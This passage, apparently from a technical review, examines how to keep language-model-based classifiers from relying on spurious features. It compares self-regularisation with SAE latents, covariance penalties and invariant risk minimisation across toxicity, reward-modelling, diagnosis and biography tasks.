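The method is called self-regularisation because, in principle, the language model that produces the embeddings also interprets them. In the experiments, though, GPT-4o-mini interpreted them. It could answer "Cannot Tell" if it found no pattern in a latent's excerpts, and it checked each summary in a separate conversation before rating the latent's relevance.

*Self-Regularization with Latent Space Explanations for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the full guidelines for rating relevance. The toxicity guideline lists harms, including violent crime, requests for private information, attacks on people's personal characteristics, and self-harm. The helpfulness guideline includes signs that a chatbot is "knowledgeable in world-wide knowledge", which explains why GPT-4o-mini rated the latent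 for Japanese mayonnaise and video games as relevant. A more capable rater following the same guideline might well have done the same. The helpfulness prompt also contains an instruction to be "as subjective as possible", while the other two contain instructions to be objective.

The diagnosis guideline has a more serious problem. The classifier has to predict whether a patient has pneumonia or an upper respiratory tract infection, such as a cold. Wu and colleagues chose these diseases because their symptoms are similar. But the guideline covers only upper respiratory tract infections. It lists fever, cough, a runny nose, sore throat and tiredness, several of which are also common in pneumonia, and omits chest pain and breathlessness, which would help to distinguish the two. A rater who followed it closely could put a latent for breathlessness in C⁻.

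### The covariance alternative

Research on fairness offers another penalty, which measures whether the classifier's predictions rise and fall with an unintended feature:

covariance ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) · f(xᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the feature's activation in text i, and z̄ is its average over all texts. The covariance captures indirect as well as direct use of a feature. If a job recommender is no longer given an applicant's gender but infers it from the name "Alice", its recommendations still covary with gender.

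Wu and colleagues rejected this penalty because most latents are active in very few texts, which makes their average activation hard to estimate. If a latent is active in a share p of texts, and its activations there have a standard deviation of σ, then estimating their mean to within d with 95% confidence takes about

n = (1/p) · (1.96σ/d)²

texts. For p = 1% and d = 0.1σ, this is 100 × 384.16 = 38,416, while many labelled datasets have only a few thousand texts.

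This argument is weaker for the features that are likely to matter most. The formatting latent that Bricken and colleagues found was active in 10–15% of the examples in three datasets, and at that rate the formula gives only about 2,600 to 3,800 texts. Estimating an average activation also doesn't require labels, so Wu and colleagues could have used the 711,000 queries they trained the SAE on. However, a latent may be more or less common in those queries than in the task data. The calculation is most convincing for datasets such as the diagnosis dataset, which has 529 conversations in total.

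### Which proxies the penalty catches

The penalty that Wu and colleagues chose depends only on directions, so it can be computed without any texts. They expect it to catch unintended features that the rater missed, provided that these resemble ones in C⁻. A two-dimensional example shows how far this goes. Suppose a diagnosis classifier should ignore which hospital a record comes from, and the hospital's name has the direction (1, 0). The other directions are also invented:

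| Feature the classifier could use | Direction | Penalty per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's name | (1, 0) | 1.0β |
| The city it is in | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8β |
| Its doctors' habit of abbreviating "patient" | (0, 1) | 0 |

The classifier incurs almost the same penalty for using the city as for using the name, even if the city is not in C⁻, because the two have similar directions. But it incurs no penalty for using the abbreviation, even if the abbreviation appears in every record from this hospital and in no others. Records from the hospital then have the embedding (1, 1), and all others have (0, 0). Subtracting the name leaves (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the classifier can still identify the hospital perfectly from the second entry without a penalty.

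A covariance penalty would detect this. If half of the records come from the hospital, and the classifier gives those records a 90% probability of pneumonia and the others 10%, the covariance between coming from the hospital and the predicted probability is 0.2, whichever entry the classifier uses. The penalty on directions, by contrast, detects features that resemble an unintended one in the embedding, but not every feature that predicts it.

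The classifier can sometimes use even a similar feature without penalty. Weights of (0, 1.67) give the city's embedding (0.8, 0.6) a score of 1, so the classifier can recognise the city by its second entry alone if it uses a larger weight. The penalty can also affect a legitimate feature. If a symptom had the direction (0.6, 0.8), putting weight along that direction would add a penalty of 0.6β per unit, even if the symptom were equally common in every hospital.

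This is a serious limitation for a sensitive feature such as gender. Names and pronouns probably have directions similar to gender's, but a proxy such as a career break may not. The three tasks in the experiments don't test whether the method removes the influence of a sensitive feature.

### Results on three tasks

The three tasks differ in how far the test data depart from the training data:

- **Toxicity detection.** The training texts were user queries from HH-RLHF, and the test used ToxicChat. A training query counted as harmful if it came from the part of HH-RLHF in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, and as safe if it came from the part in which they wanted help.
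- **Reward modelling.** The classifier predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. It trained on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, and the test was RewardBench, a benchmark with 2,985 pairs.
- **Disease diagnosis.** Training and test conversations between patients and doctors both came from Dxy, a dataset collected on a Chinese medical platform.

Wu and colleagues compared their method with asking Mistral directly and with several generic ways of training a classifier. Early stopping keeps the version of the classifier with the best validation accuracy, and all the methods below it in the table use it too. Dropout sets random inputs to zero during training. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right, and label smoothing trains it towards slightly less than full confidence. The table gives averages in per cent, with standard deviations over six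 random seeds for the F1 scores and for reward modelling:

| Method | Toxicity: accuracy | Toxicity: F1 | Reward modelling: accuracy | Diagnosis: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Mistral directly | 87.93 | 29.01 ± 0.33 | 59.03 ± 0.39 | 52.43 ± 1.85 |
| Asking it to reason first | 89.40 | 33.74 ± 1.07 | 60.82 ± 0.23 | 49.08 ± 0.70 |
| No regularisation | 66.15 | 40.81 ± 2.79 | 67.26 ± 0.96 | 61.93 ± 5.77 |
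| Early stopping | 66.62 | 40.99 ± 2.38 | 69.01 ± 0.97 | 63.16 ± 3.66 |
| Dropout | 67.08 | 41.43 ± 2.27 | 69.09 ± 0.56 | 64.65 ± 3.30 |
| Weight regularisation | 68.08 | 42.68 ± 2.30 | 69.20 ± 0.99 | 63.93 ± 2.33 |
| Focal loss | 66.22 | 41.25 ± 4.20 | 68.07 ± 1.58 | 64.70 ± 3.39 |
| Label smoothing | 65.63 | 40.44 ± 1.26 | 69.02 ± 0.99 | 65.15 ± 3.61 |
| Spectral regularisation | 69.60 | 44.79 ± 1.83 | 71.47 ± 0.54 | 64.21 ± 3.81 |
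| Self-regularisation | 75.62 | 50.38 ± 0.63 | 72.44 ± 0.14 | 68.18 ± 6.11 |

Self-regularisation had the highest F1 on every task, beating the best alternative by 5.59 points on toxicity, 0.97 on reward modelling (where F1 equals accuracy) and 3.03 on diagnosis. The gains on toxicity and reward modelling are about seven and four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds.

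The gain on diagnosis could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 2.9 points. The test set was also small. The diagnosis accuracies of all eight trained classifiers are multiples of 1/624, which is what six runs on 104 conversations would produce. If that was the setup, the method classified two or three more conversations correctly per run than label smoothing did.

The diagnosis experiment also changed between the two versions of the paper. The earlier version gives F1 scores of 66.57 for self-regularisation and 65.26 for the best alternative. It gives an accuracy of 62.98% for early stopping, compared with 73.88% in the final version. The looser of the two cutoffs for relevance appears only in the final version's appendix. The toxicity and reward-modelling results are identical in both versions, so they probably come from the stricter cutoff, under which only a "Yes" counts.

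The size of the gains fits the break-even condition. The toxicity labels in the training data record which part of HH-RLHF a query came from, so any difference in style between the two groups of writers predicts the label. Such differences should predict the label much less well in ToxicChat, which consists of queries that people typed into a public chatbot for their own purposes. In the diagnosis data, the correlations should be about the same in training and test, so there is little reason to expect excluding unintended features to help.

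### The share of toxic messages

The published toxicity results cannot all be correct as described. Wu and colleagues give a toxic share of 7.33% for the 2,853 test queries, which is 209 queries. An accuracy of 75.62% means about 696 errors. Since FP and FN together make up the errors, F1 is highest if the classifier catches every toxic query:

F1 ≤ 2 × 209 / (2 × 209 + 696) = 37.5%

The reported score is 50.38%, and the scores of the other seven trained classifiers are also above their limits. The "macro" F1 mentioned in the results table's caption, normally an average over both classes, cannot explain this. With that average, Mistral's accuracy of 87.93% would imply a score of at least 46%, but its reported score is 29.01%.

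The way the dataset was built suggests a better explanation. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an automatic filter to set aside texts that were almost certainly harmless, and evaluated classifiers only on the texts that people had labelled. They report that people labelled 5,634 of the 10,166 texts, and that half of the whole set was for testing. Half of 5,634 is 2,817, close to the 2,853 queries that Wu and colleagues used. The 7.33% in Wu and colleagues is therefore probably the toxic share of the *whole* test half, which would contain about 373 toxic texts. If nearly all of these are among the 2,853 queries, the real toxic share of those queries is about 13%, and the limit on F1 rises to 51.7%.

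With 373 toxic queries, the published accuracies and F1 scores imply roughly these counts:

| Method | Toxic queries caught | Toxic queries missed | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Mistral directly | 70 | 303 | 41 |
| Early stopping | 331 | 42 | 910 |
| Spectral regularisation | 352 | 21 | 846 |
| Self-regularisation | 353 | 20 | 676 |

The reconstruction supports the method. Self-regularisation produced fewer false alarms and fewer misses than early stopping. Changing the score at which a classifier flags a message only trades one kind of error for the other, so self-regularisation must have ranked the messages better. Its advantage over spectral regularisation is almost entirely due to fewer false alarms, as one would expect if the other classifiers were flagging harmless messages for their style. But it still flagged more than a quarter of the harmless queries, which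 is far too many for most uses.

### Subtraction without the penalty

To find out which parts of the method matter, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | Toxicity | Reward modelling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.38 | 72.44 | 68.18 |
| No fine-tuning of the SAE | 49.45 | 70.90 | 63.33 |
| No penalty, only subtraction | 40.78 | 67.54 | 64.14 |
| Early stopping | 40.99 | 69.01 | 63.16 |

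Subtraction alone was no better than early stopping on toxicity and slightly worse on reward modelling. The penalty therefore seems to account for most of the benefit of combining the two. Testing the penalty without subtraction would show whether subtraction contributes anything.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure of subtraction to indirect influence, where the classifier can use other features that correlate with the removed ones. This is plausible, but the hospital example shows that the penalty would not prevent indirect influence unless the correlated features also had directions similar to those of the removed features.

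Another possible explanation for the result is that subtraction leaves a small part of the concept behind. If 10% of the pattern for formatting requests remains, a classifier can make its weight along that direction ten times as large and recover the full effect on the score. The penalty discourages this because it grows in proportion to the weight. SHIFT may have avoided the problem in the biographies because a few latents carried most of the information about gender.

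Subtraction may also remove little. The excerpts that activate a latent can end anywhere in a text, but the classifier receives only the embedding of the last token. People rarely end a message with "According", for instance, so the latent for that word would seldom be active in that embedding. The penalty would still apply to the latent's direction.

### Selection or shrinkage

Because the penalty covers so many directions, it may work partly by shrinking all the weights. This can happen even in two dimensions. Suppose there are four unintended directions, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. One unit of weight along any of them costs β times the sum of its overlaps with all four:

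1 + 0.71 + 0 + 0.71 = 2.41

An intended feature at 22.5° is not on the list, but its overlaps are 0.92, 0.92, 0.38 and 0.38, which add up to 2.61. The penalty for using it is therefore slightly larger than for the unintended features.

Mistral's embeddings have 4,096 entries, so the SAE has 16 latents for every dimension. Two random directions in a space of this size have an average overlap of about √(2/(π × 4,096)) = 0.0125. If 40,000 latents were unintended and their directions were random, one unit of weight in any direction would add about 500β to the penalty. If that direction belonged to an unintended latent, the penalty would be only about 1β higher, or 0.2%. The classifier could no longer avoid the penalty by using a different direction, as it did in the hospital example, but the penalty would hardly distinguish intended features from unintended ones.

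Real latents are not random and probably cluster in some parts of the space, where the penalty is stronger. This could make the penalty more selective than the calculation suggests, or it could discourage the use of intended features that lie in a crowded region. The length of each latent's direction also matters, since doubling it doubles the penalty.

The baselines show that shrinking the weights helps on its own. Spectral regularisation penalises the spectral norm of the classifier's weight matrix, which in logistic regression is a single row, so its spectral norm is its length. Ordinary weight regularisation therefore penalises the same quantity, yet the two methods' scores differ by more than 2 points on both toxicity and reward modelling. The difference presumably comes from the strength or exact form of the penalty, which suggests that the lower-scoring version was not well tuned.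 Wu and colleagues tried only three strengths for it.

Self-regularisation scored 3.43 points higher than early stopping on reward modelling and 9.39 points higher on toxicity. Spectral regularisation, a generic penalty, gained 2.46 and 3.80 points over the same baseline. Most of the improvement on reward modelling may therefore not depend on the choice of features. The remaining 5.59 points on toxicity are better evidence that the choice matters, unless a better-tuned generic penalty would have matched self-regularisation there.

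Wu and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen latents. This control would also be less informative here than it was for SHIFT, which had only a few dozen unintended latents. If 40,000 of 50,000 rated latents were unintended, a random set of 40,000 would contain about 32,000 of them, so the two penalties would largely overlap. A sharper test would penalise 5,000 latents rated "No" in one classifier and 5,000 rated "Yes" in another, with the strength tuned separately for each. If both classifiers did equally well on ToxicChat, the ratings would not explain the gain. A second test could use pairs of texts with and without a word such as "According".

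### Strength and layer

Wu and colleagues tested other values of β on reward modelling only. Accuracy stayed near its peak for β from 0.75 to 6, and was at least 70.0% over a wide range. An accuracy of 70.0% is higher than early stopping's 69.01% but lower than spectral regularisation's 71.47%. A poorly chosen β could therefore remove the method's advantage over the best generic penalty.

Accuracy was highest at β = 3, reaching 72.44%, which is also the main result for this task. This suggests that Wu and colleagues used the benchmark to choose β, although they also report the best of several settings for some of the baselines. Developers who have to choose β on held-out training data will tend to choose too small a value, because relying on unintended features still raises accuracy there. The best β also depends on how many latents are in C⁻ and how long their directions are, so 3 may not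 suit another SAE.

The method beat early stopping at all four layers tested (the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd), and both did best in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues used the 16th layer for all their main experiments because the ordinary classifier performed best there, which avoids favouring their own method.

### Another use for the ratings

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses relevance ratings to add intended features instead of penalising unintended ones. The method looks for latents that a language model has rated as relevant but that never activate on the existing training texts, then has a language model write new texts that activate them. For toxicity detection, one such latent responds to questions about robbing banks and houses, and another to cheating in exams. The latent for "According" was again rated irrelevant.

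Li and colleagues measured toxicity detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on the threshold for flagging a message. Their method scored 62.6%, compared with 49.6% for training on the full human-annotated dataset and 58.8% for the best of seven other ways to generate texts. Scores rose steadily as the new texts' coverage of the missing latents increased from 30% to 100%. They also report that the ratings largely agreed with human judgement. These results make it more likely that the ratings identify useful features, but they do not test the penalty, because adding training texts about robbery does not stop a classifier from relying on a writer's style.

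## Using several data sources to expose unstable correlations

Relevance ratings depend on how well a person or a language model understands the task. Developers with training data from several sources can instead check whether a feature predicts the label equally well in each. If academic formatting predicts the correct label 95% of the time in one dataset and 85% in another, its link to the label probably depends on how people collected the data, and may weaken further elsewhere. In principle, nobody has to name the feature or judge its relevance.

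In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a training method on this idea, calling each data source an environment. In their example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, compared with 90% in another. The correlation between pasture and the label differs between the countries, but a cow's shape identifies it in both. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, which discards information about which correlations vary.

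### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is the best possible one in every environment. A classifier that relies on the background fails this condition, because the best weight for "green" differs between the two countries. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

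minimise over s: Σₑ [Rₑ(s) + λ · (dRₑ(w·s)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here s is the classifier's score and Rₑ(s) is its average loss in environment e. The dummy scale w multiplies every score and stays fixed at 1 during training. The derivative measures how fast the loss in that environment would change if every score were scaled up slightly. If it is zero, no rescaling would improve the classifier in that environment. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

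Suppose the toxicity detector from the worked example has two sources of training data. Formatting is right 95% of the time in source A and 85% in source B, and the intended feature is right 80% of the time in both. For a classifier that uses one feature with weight θ, the derivative in each source is

θ × (probability given to the label the feature points to − share of messages in which the feature is right)

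A classifier that uses only formatting, trained on both sources together, gets a weight of 2.20 and gives a probability of 90%. This is too low for source A and too high for source B, so the derivatives are −0.11 and +0.11. The best weight is 2.94 for source A and 1.73 for source B, so only a weight of zero removes the penalty in both. A classifier that uses only the intended feature gives a probability of 80%, which is correct in both sources, so its penalty is zero.

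With both features available and λ = 100, IRM raises the weight on the intended feature from 1.39 to about 1.8 and lowers the weight on formatting from 2.20 to about 1.2. The intended feature then determines the detector's prediction whenever the two features conflict.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, where colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time in all three environments. Test accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary training and 66.9% with IRM, close to the 73.0% of a network given only greyscale images.

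A single scale is a crude check, though, because a source might need more weight on one feature and less on another, and these effects can cancel out and leave the derivative at zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the right features even in very simple problems, and then generalise worse than ordinary training. The guarantee Arjovsky and colleagues prove for linear models can also require more environments as the input size grows, although two were enough in their experiments.

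### Three ways for a shortcut to arise

In November 2026, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether IRM works on text regardless of how a shortcut arises. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to turn each text into an embedding of 768 numbers, and trained only a linear classifier on top. The three tasks were to recognise helpful book reviews, sort news articles into four topics, and tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Each task had two training environments and a test set with the shortcut reversed. The shortcuts arose in three ways:

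- **The label produces the feature.** The researchers inserted a word that depended on the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before function words throughout the text. It matched the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test. They also added errors to the training labels at a rate of 20%, which made the rest of the text a weaker guide.
- **A hidden cause produces both.** A hidden variable changed some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment, 10% in the other, and always in the test.
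- **Selection links them.** The researchers inserted nothing, but picked texts so that an existing feature fitted the label in 70% or 90% of them. For plot descriptions the feature was length, with long romances and short thrillers as the typical cases. The test contained only exceptions, such as short romances.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Shortcut | Task | In-distribution: ordinary | In-distribution: IRM | Reversed test: ordinary | Reversed test: IRM |
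|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the label | Book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| From the label | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| From the label | Film genres | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Hidden cause | Book reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Hidden cause | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Hidden cause | Film genres | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
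| Selection | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | Film genres | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points on the reversed tests and lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points in distribution. The largest gain was on film genres with a shortcut derived from the label. The ordinary classifier's accuracy of 14.7% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must usually have followed the inserted word.

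A complete reversal is the most favourable test for IRM. If new data mixed ordinary and reversed texts, IRM would be more accurate on film genres, with the inserted word as the shortcut, once about 4% of the texts were reversed. On news, with length as the shortcut, more than 36% of the texts would have to be reversed.

The researchers also chose λ by looking at accuracy on reversed data, which a developer would not have. This matters little for the shortcuts from the label and from selection, where IRM beat ordinary training at almost every value of λ they tried. The hidden-cause results are less secure, because ordinary training beat IRM in every hidden-cause comparison in the search over λ. On book reviews with 20% label errors, for example, ordinary training scored 75.2% and IRM at most 72.3% in the search, whereas the main results are 50.1% for ordinary training and 63.8% for IRM. Grunenwald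 and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Whether IRM helped also depended on the label errors. On news with an inserted word and no added errors, ordinary training reached 80.7% on reversed data, while IRM with λ = 100 reached only 73.3%. Here the text itself predicted the label better than the shortcut did, so IRM had little to correct. With errors at a rate of 25%, ordinary training reached 30.9% and IRM 80.5%.

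### Gender in biographies

Grunenwald and colleagues studied a more realistic shortcut using the biographies dataset. They paired mostly male professions with mostly female ones, such as physician and nurse, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The person's gender was the usual one for their profession in 99% of the biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. The test used only exceptions, such as female physicians and male nurses.

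Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average test accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar embeddings (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five least similar (from 58.4% to 85.3%), probably because gender is a more useful clue when the professions are hard to distinguish. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1% but was still below chance.

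The words that reveal gender occur naturally in these texts, but the researchers controlled how strongly gender predicted profession. They also gave a quarter of the training examples the wrong profession, to stop profession-specific vocabulary from dominating. In a single run with six professions, a model trained the ordinary way scored 70.6% on reversed data, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed gender.

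### Actors' names and lost accuracy

Inserted words such as "moon" have nothing to do with the task, but an actor's name can carry associations that DistilBERT learned from its earlier training. Grunenwald and colleagues replaced actors' names in 5% of a set of film reviews, using Morgan Freeman for positive reviews and Adam Sandler for negative ones. The names followed this rule every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The researchers then tested each review in its original form, with the name that fitted its sentiment, and with the misleading name:

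| | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 10 | IRM, λ = 75 | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all versions | 73.9% | 74.5% | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| Average accuracy lost with the misleading name | 18.6 points | 14.6 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Loss on negative reviews | 22.1 points | 17.9 | 12.4 | 14.8 |
| Loss on positive reviews | 15.1 points | 11.4 | −0.1 | −5.1 |

A weak penalty slightly reduced reliance on the names, and the 0.6-point gain in accuracy was within the variation between runs. The strongest penalty reduced the average loss by about three-quarters but lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. Even on the original reviews, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The names probably share directions in the embedding with words that express sentiment, so a classifier that stops using those directions also loses legitimate evidence.

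The average loss of 4.9 points also hides an overcorrection. At λ = 100, adding Morgan Freeman's name to negative reviews still caused errors, but adding Adam Sandler's name to positive reviews made the classifier more accurate. Both names now pushed predictions towards "positive", so the setting with the lowest average loss was not the best one. A developer would notice this only by checking each name separately.

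### Natural sources

Results are much weaker when researchers use existing data sources unchanged. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen environments and IRM averaged 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

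On Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when the researchers chose settings using held-out data from the training environments. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A developer who cannot see the test data may therefore fail to find the value of λ at which IRM works.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of natural shifts, includes three tasks with text or code. IRM was slightly less accurate than ordinary training on Amazon reviews by new users (52.4% versus 53.8%) and on completing Python code from new projects (64.3% versus 67.9%). It raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56.0% to 66.3%, but the paper attributes this gain to the implementation showing the model more examples from small groups. Group DRO, which directly trains for the group with the worst performance, reached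 70.0%.

Two explanations for these failures do not count against the principle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the natural environments in their image datasets change how the pictures look but probably not how a picture relates to its label. A dog is labelled "dog" whether it appears in a cartoon or a photograph, so there may be no unstable shortcut to remove. Arjovsky and colleagues had also predicted that ordinary training would often do well when people assign labels by looking at the input, because people apply much the same rule in every source.

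Grunenwald and colleagues also conclude that success depends on whether the environments show that the shortcut is unstable while the intended feature stays reliable. Their experiments support this, but only for a linear classifier on fixed embeddings. In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) gave IRM suitable environments and trained all of BERT on textual inference. In a toy version of the task with a small network, IRM raised accuracy on reversed data from 0% to 100%. On real sentences with an artificial marker that always pointed to the wrong label, it raised BERT's accuracy from 79.2% to 83.5%, while a model trained without the markers scored 88.9%.

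The gain was smaller still for shortcuts that occur naturally. Accuracy rose from 62.6% to 65.1% on sentence pairs where clues in the second sentence were misleading, but fell from 97.4% to 91.4% where they were helpful. IRM needed a common, strong shortcut and a large training set. With less data, some runs produced nearly random predictions. IRM also did not improve results on HANS, whose shortcuts differ somewhat from those the environments targeted.

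To make these environments, Dranker and colleagues trained a model that saw only the suspected clues. They used its predictions to sort the training examples, then sampled environments in which the clues were right 70% and 90% of the time. Grunenwald and colleagues also used their knowledge of each shortcut to build environments. A developer who knows this much could instead balance the data or give more weight to examples that conflict with the shortcut. Neither group compared IRM with those methods. The strongest results therefore do not show that IRM can find a shortcut nobody suspected.

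### Stable shortcuts and unstable intended features

IRM cannot detect a shortcut that is equally strong in every source. If formatting predicts the correct label 90% of the time in both sources of the worked example, the ordinary classifier has the lowest loss in each, so its penalty is zero and IRM leaves it unchanged. Grunenwald and colleagues confirmed that IRM behaves like ordinary training when the correlation between shortcut and label is the same in both environments. Even a small difference in that correlation often improved the results, and larger differences generally helped more.

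Real data sources can easily share an unintended correlation. The synthetic datasets in which Bricken and colleagues found the formatting latent probably all had its correlation with harmlessness, so comparing them might not have exposed it. Splitting one dataset at random does not help, because the correlations in the parts then differ only by chance. IRM also could not have separated gender from profession in the earlier biography experiment, because every professor was male and every nurse female. Comparing sources also cannot identify a sensitive feature that predicts the label equally well in all of them.

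The criterion can also penalise the use of an intended feature. Suppose half of the messages in source A are toxic but only 10% in source B. In both sources, the intended feature correctly identifies 80% of toxic messages and 80% of harmless ones. When the feature indicates that a message is toxic, the probability that it really is toxic is 80% in source A but only 31% in source B. Because these probabilities differ, IRM would penalise a classifier for relying on the feature. Developers can avoid this by balancing the labels within each source, as Grunenwald and colleagues did. Balancing does not help if the meaning of the label changes, for instance because annotators at one source count swearing as toxic and those at another do not.

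Choosing sources therefore involves a judgement much like the one that IRM seems to avoid. David Lopez-Paz, who helped to develop IRM, explains in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that deciding which changes should leave the answer the same and deciding which variables the answer should depend on are versions of the same problem. In Eisenstein's restaurant example, splitting the reviews by city would expose the link between pizza and praise, because tastes differ between cities, but splitting them by month probably would not. Splitting them by how often reviewers use sarcasm would make "delicious" look unstable, although it is one of the words the classifier needs.
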